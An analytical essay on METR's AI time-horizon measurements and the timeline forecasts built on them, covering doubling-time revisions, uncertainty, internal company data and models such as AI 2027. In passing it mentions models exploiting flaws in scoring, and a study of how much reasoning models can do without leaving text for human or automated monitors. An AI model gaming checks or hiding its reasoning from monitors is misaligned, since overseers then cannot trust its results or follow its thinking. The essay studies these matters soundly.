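METR, the testing organisation whose agent tasks Aschenbrenner cited, measures the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert needs. This time horizon includes the gains from every kind of compute, so a forecaster who uses it does not have to divide progress between pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and longer answers. It has doubled every few months, and METR's estimates of the doubling time have shortened as it has revised its tasks.

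### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure after finding that the time experts take on a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR's explanation was that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. When a task has too few valid human times, METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*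 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

The model then makes six separate attempts at each task, generally with the same instructions and tools, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff check suspicious successes for cases in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

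Here p is the probability of success and t is the task's length. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon of 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

Suppose a model makes six attempts at each of 30 tasks, ten at each of three lengths:

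| Task length | Successes in 60 attempts | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 48 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds of success fall fourfold each time task length grows fourfold, so the curve passes through all three points. The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If a later model had a two-hour horizon and the same slope, its odds of success would double at every length. It would succeed on 89% of the 15-minute attempts and 33% of the four-hour ones.

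METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Extending the curve behind these estimates to 99% would give about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) points out that a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the range independently, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. If the model in the example solved 20 of the four-hour attempts instead of 12 and had the same results on the rest, its 50% horizon would rise to about 80 minutes, but its 80% horizon would fall to about 12 minutes.

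### What an hour on the scale means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times are for capable newcomers, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, so METR thinks they are probably too long for someone who does similar work every day. Tadepalli notes that METR also pays the testers a bonus for beating everyone else's time, which by METR's own account pushes the estimates towards a lower bound. The net effect of these opposing biases is unclear.

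The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models they studied, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been independent. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent. Six independent attempts with a 50% chance of success would produce at least one success 98% of the time, but GPT-5 succeeded at least once on only about two-thirds of those tasks.

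The curve also can't show when during a task an agent goes wrong. Success could fall with task length because an agent runs a steady risk of error every minute, or because more of the long tasks are too hard for it from the start. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, concludes that only repeated runs of the same task can separate these explanations. Checking an agent's work along the way would help much more if the risk is steady.

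METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can check. METR rates them on 16 "messiness" factors, and Tadepalli reports an average score of 3.2, with no task above 8. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, it found that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons at any given date.

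### Revisions of the doubling time

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) released a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, the following January. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models and found that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks.

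This apparent speed-up came mostly from the new tasks, since the models had not changed. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time measured from 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

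The third estimate, a doubling time of about 3.6 months, comes from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

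A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so growth in OOMs per year is 0.301 times the number of doublings per year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 0.5 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 0.8 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.2 |
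| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.0 |

Over three years, the first rate multiplies task length by about 35 and the last by 1,000. But the November figure is weak evidence of a further acceleration. Its doubling time of about 110 days is within the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for models since 2023, and is longer than the doubling time for models since 2024.

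These are OOMs of task length, so a forecaster can't add them to OOMs of compute. METR's method gives no basis for treating a tenfold longer task as equivalent to a tenfold larger training run, even though the last rate matches the one OOM of effective compute a year in Aschenbrenner's count.

The shape of the trend is uncertain too. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four different curves fit the newer data about equally well and give very different forecasts. A doubling time summarises past growth, and the data give little reason to prefer a forecast with a constant growth rate to one with accelerating growth.

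### How uncertain the longest horizons are

The figures below are from Time Horizon 1.1, except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR researcher Cotra reported in March 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
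| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom because METR had few tasks that the model could not do. METR had 19 software-engineering tasks that it estimated would take a person over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, which leaves few failures for estimating where the curve crosses 50%. The lengths of those tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its full set. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

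Choices in the analysis matter more for models with long horizons. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, although its high scores on them look legitimate. METR also estimated that correcting errors in the human completion times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

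When growth is this fast, large errors in the estimated time horizon have a modest effect on dates. The whole interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a recheck from late November, suggests that METR's growth rate is much more reliable than the time horizons themselves. It recalculated METR's results while allowing for failed human attempts, tasks with few timings and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

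This difference is expected, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons shift by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length can alter the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have caused such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, though this can't be tested with the public data. If the recorded times were right for one-minute tasks but only half of what a typical expert would need for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between, true growth would be about 10% faster in OOMs than METR's chart shows. That is too little to change the overall conclusion.

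### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could bend but not turn downwards. On all 12 measures, the new model was better than METR's type of model at predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting.

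Difficulty barely changed with task length between 2 and 30 minutes and followed nearly a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, including GPT-4. For some of these models, the new estimates fall outside METR's intervals.

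This does limited damage to METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability on its own scale, without converting it to human time, and after rescaling the points were almost identical to METR's. METR's straight line had in effect averaged over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially. Their result is still a concrete example of the general problem that *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes, which is that one more unit on an AI scale need not always mean the same improvement.

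Their warning about longer tasks may matter more for forecasts. Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond METR's current tasks, and Cotra gives a reason to expect another flat stretch. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging among colleagues, because each step depends on the one before, but they routinely split month-long projects and almost always split projects that take years of work. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. In that case, its measured horizon would rise sharply with little further gain in ability.

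Cotra doubts this will work completely. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers can complete without understanding the whole might take two months. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would separate projects that are merely big from those that are hard to divide.

### Horizons without written reasoning

A horizon includes the gains from inference but does not show how large they are. One way to estimate them is to stop models from writing out any reasoning. In June 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff did this for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They wanted to find out how much thinking a model could do without leaving text for people or monitoring software to read.

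One study measured time horizons for models forced to answer immediately, using 43 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The human times came from existing data and small trials, or from estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 where neither was available. The study fitted the same kind of curve as METR. With 50% reliability, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take a person about three minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, which is about 0.3 OOM a year.

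Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days, from METR's original study, for tasks on which models can write out their reasoning. The trends with and without written reasoning diverge after GPT-4, and they conclude that most of the capability gain since then came from written reasoning. METR's rate since 2023 is 0.8 OOM a year, so improvement without written reasoning would account for a little over a third of that rate.

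That fraction is rough. METR's agents can run commands and learn from the results, so part of the difference comes from working with a computer rather than from thinking longer. Ward and colleagues also note that reasoning models may do badly when forced to answer immediately because they have had little training in it, which would make progress without reasoning look slower than it is. The interval for their doubling time, 167 to 691 days, overlaps METR's interval of 162 to 223 days for 2019 onwards.

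A second measure supports the conclusion that progress is slower without written reasoning. Ward and colleagues also rated each question by the fewest tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days. The interval of 341 to 571 days is well outside METR's, but it is probably too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty in the token counts.

Inference compute accounts for only part of the other two-thirds of the growth, because models also learned through RL to make good use of longer reasoning. But the comparison shows how much the recent trend depends on written reasoning. If the gains from RL and longer answers ran out, improvement would slow to a rate closer to one doubling a year than to three.

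### Tasks that need judgment

RL and METR's scoring both work best where software can check the answers, so time horizons may grow fastest on the kind of work where AI is improving fastest. METR's November update tried to cover other kinds of work. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

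Both tasks resemble parts of AI research, since a researcher has to decide which experiment is worth running before any program can score the result. Two tasks are too few to show how fast this kind of judgment is improving, and a model could get much better at designing tests before it produced one that a researcher found worth using.

Epoch AI got a similar result with its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the organisation. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

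### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Data from inside AI companies allow a more direct comparison. In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time in the companies' internal work with the length implied by METR's trend. The company data came from an OpenAI post on how AI is accelerating its research and from figures Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

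METR has not measured horizons for all the newest models, so Naam estimated them from ECI scores. For the models the companies were using, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

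The matched ratios of 33 and 41 are the better measure of how far benchmark tasks differ from real ones. The other two ratios are about four times as large, apparently because they compare each company's internal work with a stronger model than the one that did the work.

The 33-fold gap between METR's time horizon and OpenAI's 12 minutes reflects several differences. METR measures tasks by how long they take a newcomer, while a company's staff already know their own code. If a newcomer needed five times as long as an employee for the same job, OpenAI's 12 minutes would become an hour on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink to about 7-fold. Much of the remaining gap could come from unclear goals and from results that people have to judge, both of which had already lowered success rates in METR's own experiments.

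Naam's article lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. Converting an ECI score into hours adds a step, and the result, 26.7 hours, exceeds the 16 hours up to which METR considered its task set reliable. An 80% horizon is also more sensitive to the slope of the curve than a 50% one. These problems make the exact ratios doubtful, but the conversion would have to be wrong by more than a factor of 30 to remove the gap.

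Another objection is that some of the tasks inside companies may be impossible, for example because an employee gave the AI the wrong files. This affects an 80% horizon far more than it might seem. In the worked example above, the model had a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The table shows what happens if some tasks of every length are impossible:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
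|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 10% | 48 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 15% | 42 minutes | under 4 minutes |
| 20% | 36 minutes | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by three quarters, while the 50% horizon falls by less than a third. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's ratios, and a comparison at 50% would be fairer. But a company that wants to hand over whole jobs also has to deal with unclear requests, so the lower figure may still be the relevant one for predicting economic effects.

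Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. This could be more serious than the gap's size. At 3.6 months per doubling, a constant 33-fold gap would delay each ability's arrival in real work by just over a year and a half, whereas a growing gap would keep lengthening the delay. But the evidence covers only four months, in which METR's trend predicts little more than one doubling. Employees may also have given the AI harder tasks as it improved, which would hold down the measured horizon even if the AI was getting better at every kind of task.

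The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, in which case their internal data would be weak evidence about the best models. Anthropic has not published comparable figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

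## How forecasts moved from compute to time horizons

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, giving forecasters a trend in task length that they could extend directly to a date. Nine months earlier, Aschenbrenner had linked task length to compute by converting tokens into working time at 100 tokens a minute and 40 hours a week.

| Tokens a model can use well | Equivalent working time | Extra inference compute |
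|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None (GPT-4 in 2024) |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

If each token count starts with a 3, every row implies the same rate of 100 tokens per minute of thought. For example, 300 tokens is three minutes, and 3 million is 500 hours, or about three months of work. Ten times as much inference compute therefore always covers a task ten times as long. The UK AI Security Institute's later cybersecurity tests suggest a weaker relation, since with 20 times as many tokens, models could complete tasks only about seven times as long. At that rate, 4 OOMs of inference would take a model from three-minute tasks to 20-hour ones, rather than 500-hour ones.

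The table also has no dates. Aschenbrenner used it to show how much models might gain from thinking longer, and he based his date for AGI on the count of effective compute. Once METR had measured task length over several years, forecasters could estimate dates without that count.

### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

The first prominent forecast to use time horizons, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which a company develops a "superhuman coder" in 2027. The forecast defined this as an AI that does coding work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its compute.

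Jurkovic and Lifland's simpler method extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon at 80% reliability and assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's rates since 2019 and since 2024. Each forecaster chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of working time. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks come with clear feedback and its human testers don't already know the code. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

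The forecasters also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to one on which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

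With T = 4.5 and d = 0.9, the choice of curve makes a large difference:

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (about 250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than the public does. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up algorithmic research on the way, so even their "exponential" curve bends upwards in calendar time. With these adjustments, the method gave both of them a median of 2027.

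Lifland put more weight on a second method, which treats the horizon as one obstacle among several. It starts from the point when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds an estimated number of months for each remaining gap. Growth in the horizon makes up 18 of the roughly 42 months in Lifland's median estimates. The rest is for gaps such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. The method also assumes that compute growth halves from 2029, so its forecast for later years depends on a forecast of compute as well as on task length.

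### The dispute over the faster curve

In the best-known criticism, the forum writer titotal pointed out that the faster curve reaches an infinite horizon on the same date whatever the starting horizon. As n grows, the formula approaches T/(1 − d), which is 45 months on the April 2025 settings, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 whether it starts at 15 nanoseconds or 15 minutes.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, a model with a much shorter horizon belongs on an earlier, slower part of the curve. With the April 2025 settings, a model with a one-millisecond horizon would have a doubling time of about three years and need 26 years to reach a 15-minute horizon.

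That deals with the nanosecond example, but the date still depends heavily on d. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the wait for an infinite horizon, from 45 months to 90, and METR's data are not enough to distinguish such values.

The AI Futures Project therefore relies mainly on two conceptual arguments for the faster curve. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth could never reach with a finite amount of compute. The second is that long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less new ability than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

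Both arguments make an eventual bend plausible, but neither is evidence that it happens at horizons of a few hours. The group accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until much later. Lifland's own estimates imply that the formula speeds up too early. When he estimated the difficulty of different doublings from his coding experience, his answers implied a d of about 0.93 between hours and weeks and about 0.7 between weeks and years.

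The first new data were also unfavourable. tdko noted that the faster curve in a published *AI 2027* chart reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. One of the forecasters replied that the chart showed a simplified version of the model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's faster-than-exponential runs. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than its median settings predicted.

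### How the AI Futures Model joins the two measures

Any forecast based on compute needs an estimate of how much compute is enough. Aschenbrenner based his on his comparison with schooling. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" had used the compute needed to train something like a human brain. The AI Futures Project thinks METR's time-horizon trend is better evidence than comparisons with the brain. It extends that trend in its model to the horizon at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, then calculates the effective compute required.

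According to the group, simply extending METR's chart leaves out three possibilities: growth in compute and staff may slow, AI may speed up research, and each doubling of the time horizon may get easier. The model represents the first two with a feedback loop. Human and AI coders run experiments, which also need compute. "Research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how valuable each experiment is. The results make software more efficient, though further improvements get harder to find. Better software and more training compute both raise effective compute, which lets AI take over more of the coding.

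The third factor enters when the model converts effective compute into task length. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many OOMs of effective compute as the one before, and the median value of d is 0.92. Suppose effective compute grows by one OOM a year and the horizon is doubling every six months. The next doubling then takes 0.5 OOMs, the one after takes 0.46, and all future doublings together take 0.5/0.08, or 6.25 OOMs. With these illustrative numbers, the forecast is again a count of OOMs towards a fixed total, but it uses a trend in task length instead of a comparison with schooling.

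When the horizon is tied to effective compute, a slowdown in chips or hiring delays every milestone, as it should, but d is no easier to estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, found that setting d to 1 and leaving his other settings unchanged moved his forecast for the automation of coding five years later. METR cites the same sensitivity as a limitation of time horizons, since there is little data on how far growth will depart from an exponential.

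### METR's simpler model

METR researcher Thomas Kwa responded by leaving task length out. His model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He objected that plausible values of d could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Two equations make up the core of his version:

growth of S per year = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

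ln(f / (1 − f)) = v × ln(C × S / E₅₀)

S is software efficiency, C is compute, and C × S is effective compute. L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of all tasks doubles the labour available for each of the others, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. In the second equation, E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation rises from there.

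Kwa assumed that AI could do 25 to 50% of the tasks in January 2026 and that 1/v lies between 1.5 and 4.2. Solving the second equation with these numbers shows how much more effective compute it takes to automate 99% of AI research:

| Share automated at the start | 1/v | OOMs of effective compute to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 37.5% | 2.85 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 4.2 | 10.4 |

At the start, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, for a combined 1.1 OOMs a year. At that pace, the middle row takes a little under six years, which ends close to the 2032 median in Kwa's full simulation. In that simulation, automation speeds up research, but improvements also get harder to find, and compute and staff grow more slowly from about 2029. These effects roughly cancel in the middle of the range.

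Some of the model's assumptions are conservative, since AI never automates all of the work and doublings never get easier. But the range from 3 to 10 OOMs is as wide as the uncertainty Kwa wanted to avoid. He calls his parameter values educated guesses and says the model probably can't be tested against past data, because AI did very little research before 2025. The model's advantage is that other evidence can narrow the range. Researchers can measure what share of real work AI does and how that share changes from one AI model to the next, whereas nobody can yet observe how hard it is to go from one-year tasks to two-year tasks.

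### Predicting task length from compute

Other forecasters tried to predict time horizons from compute. An early forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted METR's horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Each OOM of compute was associated with tasks about five times as long, or 3.2 times as long for the four GPT models alone. The title includes "kind of" because newer models also had better algorithms, and the plot could not separate their effect from that of compute. Task length followed release dates more closely than it followed training compute. One reader noticed that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the line through the older GPT models, which is consistent with the gains from RL and longer reasoning.

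Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separated the two causes. They looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms, and estimated that

growth in horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

where growth means the number of OOMs per year. With fixed algorithms, ten times the training compute therefore makes tasks 2.8 times as long.

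The second half of their argument is that algorithms also depend on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. In a standard economic model of research, in which new ideas get steadily harder to find, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows in proportion to experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, as they nearly did in OpenAI's data from 2018 to 2025, then all the inputs to the time horizon depend on compute, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

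Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. The company's models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

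These dates are outdated because they start from METR's seven-month doubling time, and horizons have since grown about twice as fast. The proportional rule could still hold, but the evidence for it is limited to two families of models, and the relation flattens somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

The rule also assumes that research labour never limits progress, so under it AI researchers could not speed up progress without more chips. Adding human staff to the model changes little, because halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. Adding large numbers of AI researchers could change the result a great deal.

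### The same trend with half the compute growth

A forecaster who extrapolates the time-horizon trend needs no trade-off ratios and cannot count the same gain twice, but still has to guess which horizon to use as the end point. Jurkovic uses 1.5 months and Lifland uses ten years. METR says that most months-long work requires collaboration, which its tasks do not include. Even a measured three-year horizon would not show whether an AI could replace an employee on a three-year project.

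The larger weakness is that a trend in results doesn't show what is driving it. Suppose the horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, METR's most recent rate, reaching about 120 hours a year later. Suppose compute for research and training then either keeps growing fourfold a year or slows to twofold, which is half as many OOMs a year. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, the slowdown lengthens the doubling time to 7.2 months. The example assumes that the doubling time changes immediately, that doublings get no easier, and that AI does not speed up research. A work-month is 160 hours and a work-year is 2,000.

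| 50% time horizon | Steady compute growth | Halved from February 2027 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | March 2027 | May 2027 | 6 weeks |
| One year | April 2028 | July 2029 | 15 months |
| Ten years | April 2029 | July 2031 | 27 months |

Someone extending METR's chart in February 2027 would get the first column of dates in both cases. The mistake hardly matters for month-long tasks, but for the ten-year horizon that Lifland thought necessary, it matters more than the uncertainty in the starting point. Starting from any other value in METR's interval for Opus 4.6 would move the steady dates by at most nine months.

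The slower column's doubling time of 7.2 months is almost exactly METR's original one, so the column also fits a return to the earlier pace. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that the faster pace since 2024 came from the rapid scaling of RL and would fade once RL made up most of training compute. He expected the slowdown to begin around then. METR's November 2026 estimate shows no sign of a slowdown, but a chart of horizons would show one only after it had begun. Figures on RL's share of compute and on chip production could give some warning.

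For the next year or so, time horizons are a better guide than compute, because compute growth can't change much in that time and it is so uncertain how compute translates into ability. After that, the inputs matter more, because Lifland and Jurkovic, Kwa, and Whitfill and colleagues all expected compute growth to slow between about 2028 and 2030.

### From task length to the speed of research

Kokotajlo had doubts about relying on horizons, although his group's model depended on them. He wrote that he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, if good data existed, and he worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027 because long tasks are expensive to build. In early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

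By November, the forecasters had largely made the change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even under the AI Futures Model's most aggressive settings.

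The forecasters then extended several trends that have little to do with task length, such as AI's research taste, staff reports of their own productivity and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated. They also reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the runs that matched the new estimate. Compute and horizons are still part of that model, but the forecasters now use the measured speed of research to decide which versions of it to believe.

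This measure captures the feedback from AI to AI research, which METR's chart shows only indirectly and Whitfill and colleagues assumed away. It is hard to estimate well. METR reports that its randomised trials of software developers have become unreliable, because some developers refuse to take part or hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most. Staff reports may instead overstate AI's effect. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each case, its own contribution could range from 1.2 to about 2.5 times.

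## A recount of the orders of magnitude since GPT-4

Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and December 2026, larger training runs and better pretraining algorithms together added roughly 2.5 to 3.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. At the pace of one OOM a year in Aschenbrenner's original forecast, the gain would have been 3.75 OOMs. On tasks where software can check the answers, reinforcement learning (RL) and longer answers raise the total to between 3.8 and 7.4 OOMs, depending mostly on which trade-off ratios the forecaster chooses.

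### The largest training run

Aschenbrenner expected physical training compute to grow by half an OOM a year. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, the largest run in December 2026 should therefore use

2.1e25 × 10^(0.5 × 3.75) ≈ 1.6e27 FLOP,

or 75 times as much as GPT-4. In a summary from the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still gives Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP. That is 24 times GPT-4's compute, or 1.4 OOMs, and less than a third of what the trend requires. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, when the trend stood at about 3e26, so it was ahead of schedule at the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the training compute of their 2026 flagships, and the apparent shortfall since then may be only a lack of disclosure.

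The estimate of Grok 4's training compute is also uncertain. Its reported chip hours suggest about 1.8e26 FLOP. But an older Epoch AI table puts its predecessor, Grok 3, at 4.6e26 FLOP, and xAI's description of the RL it added implies that Grok 4 used about 1.8 times as much, or roughly 8e26. The largest known run is therefore 0.9 to 1.6 OOMs above GPT-4, depending on which estimate is right.

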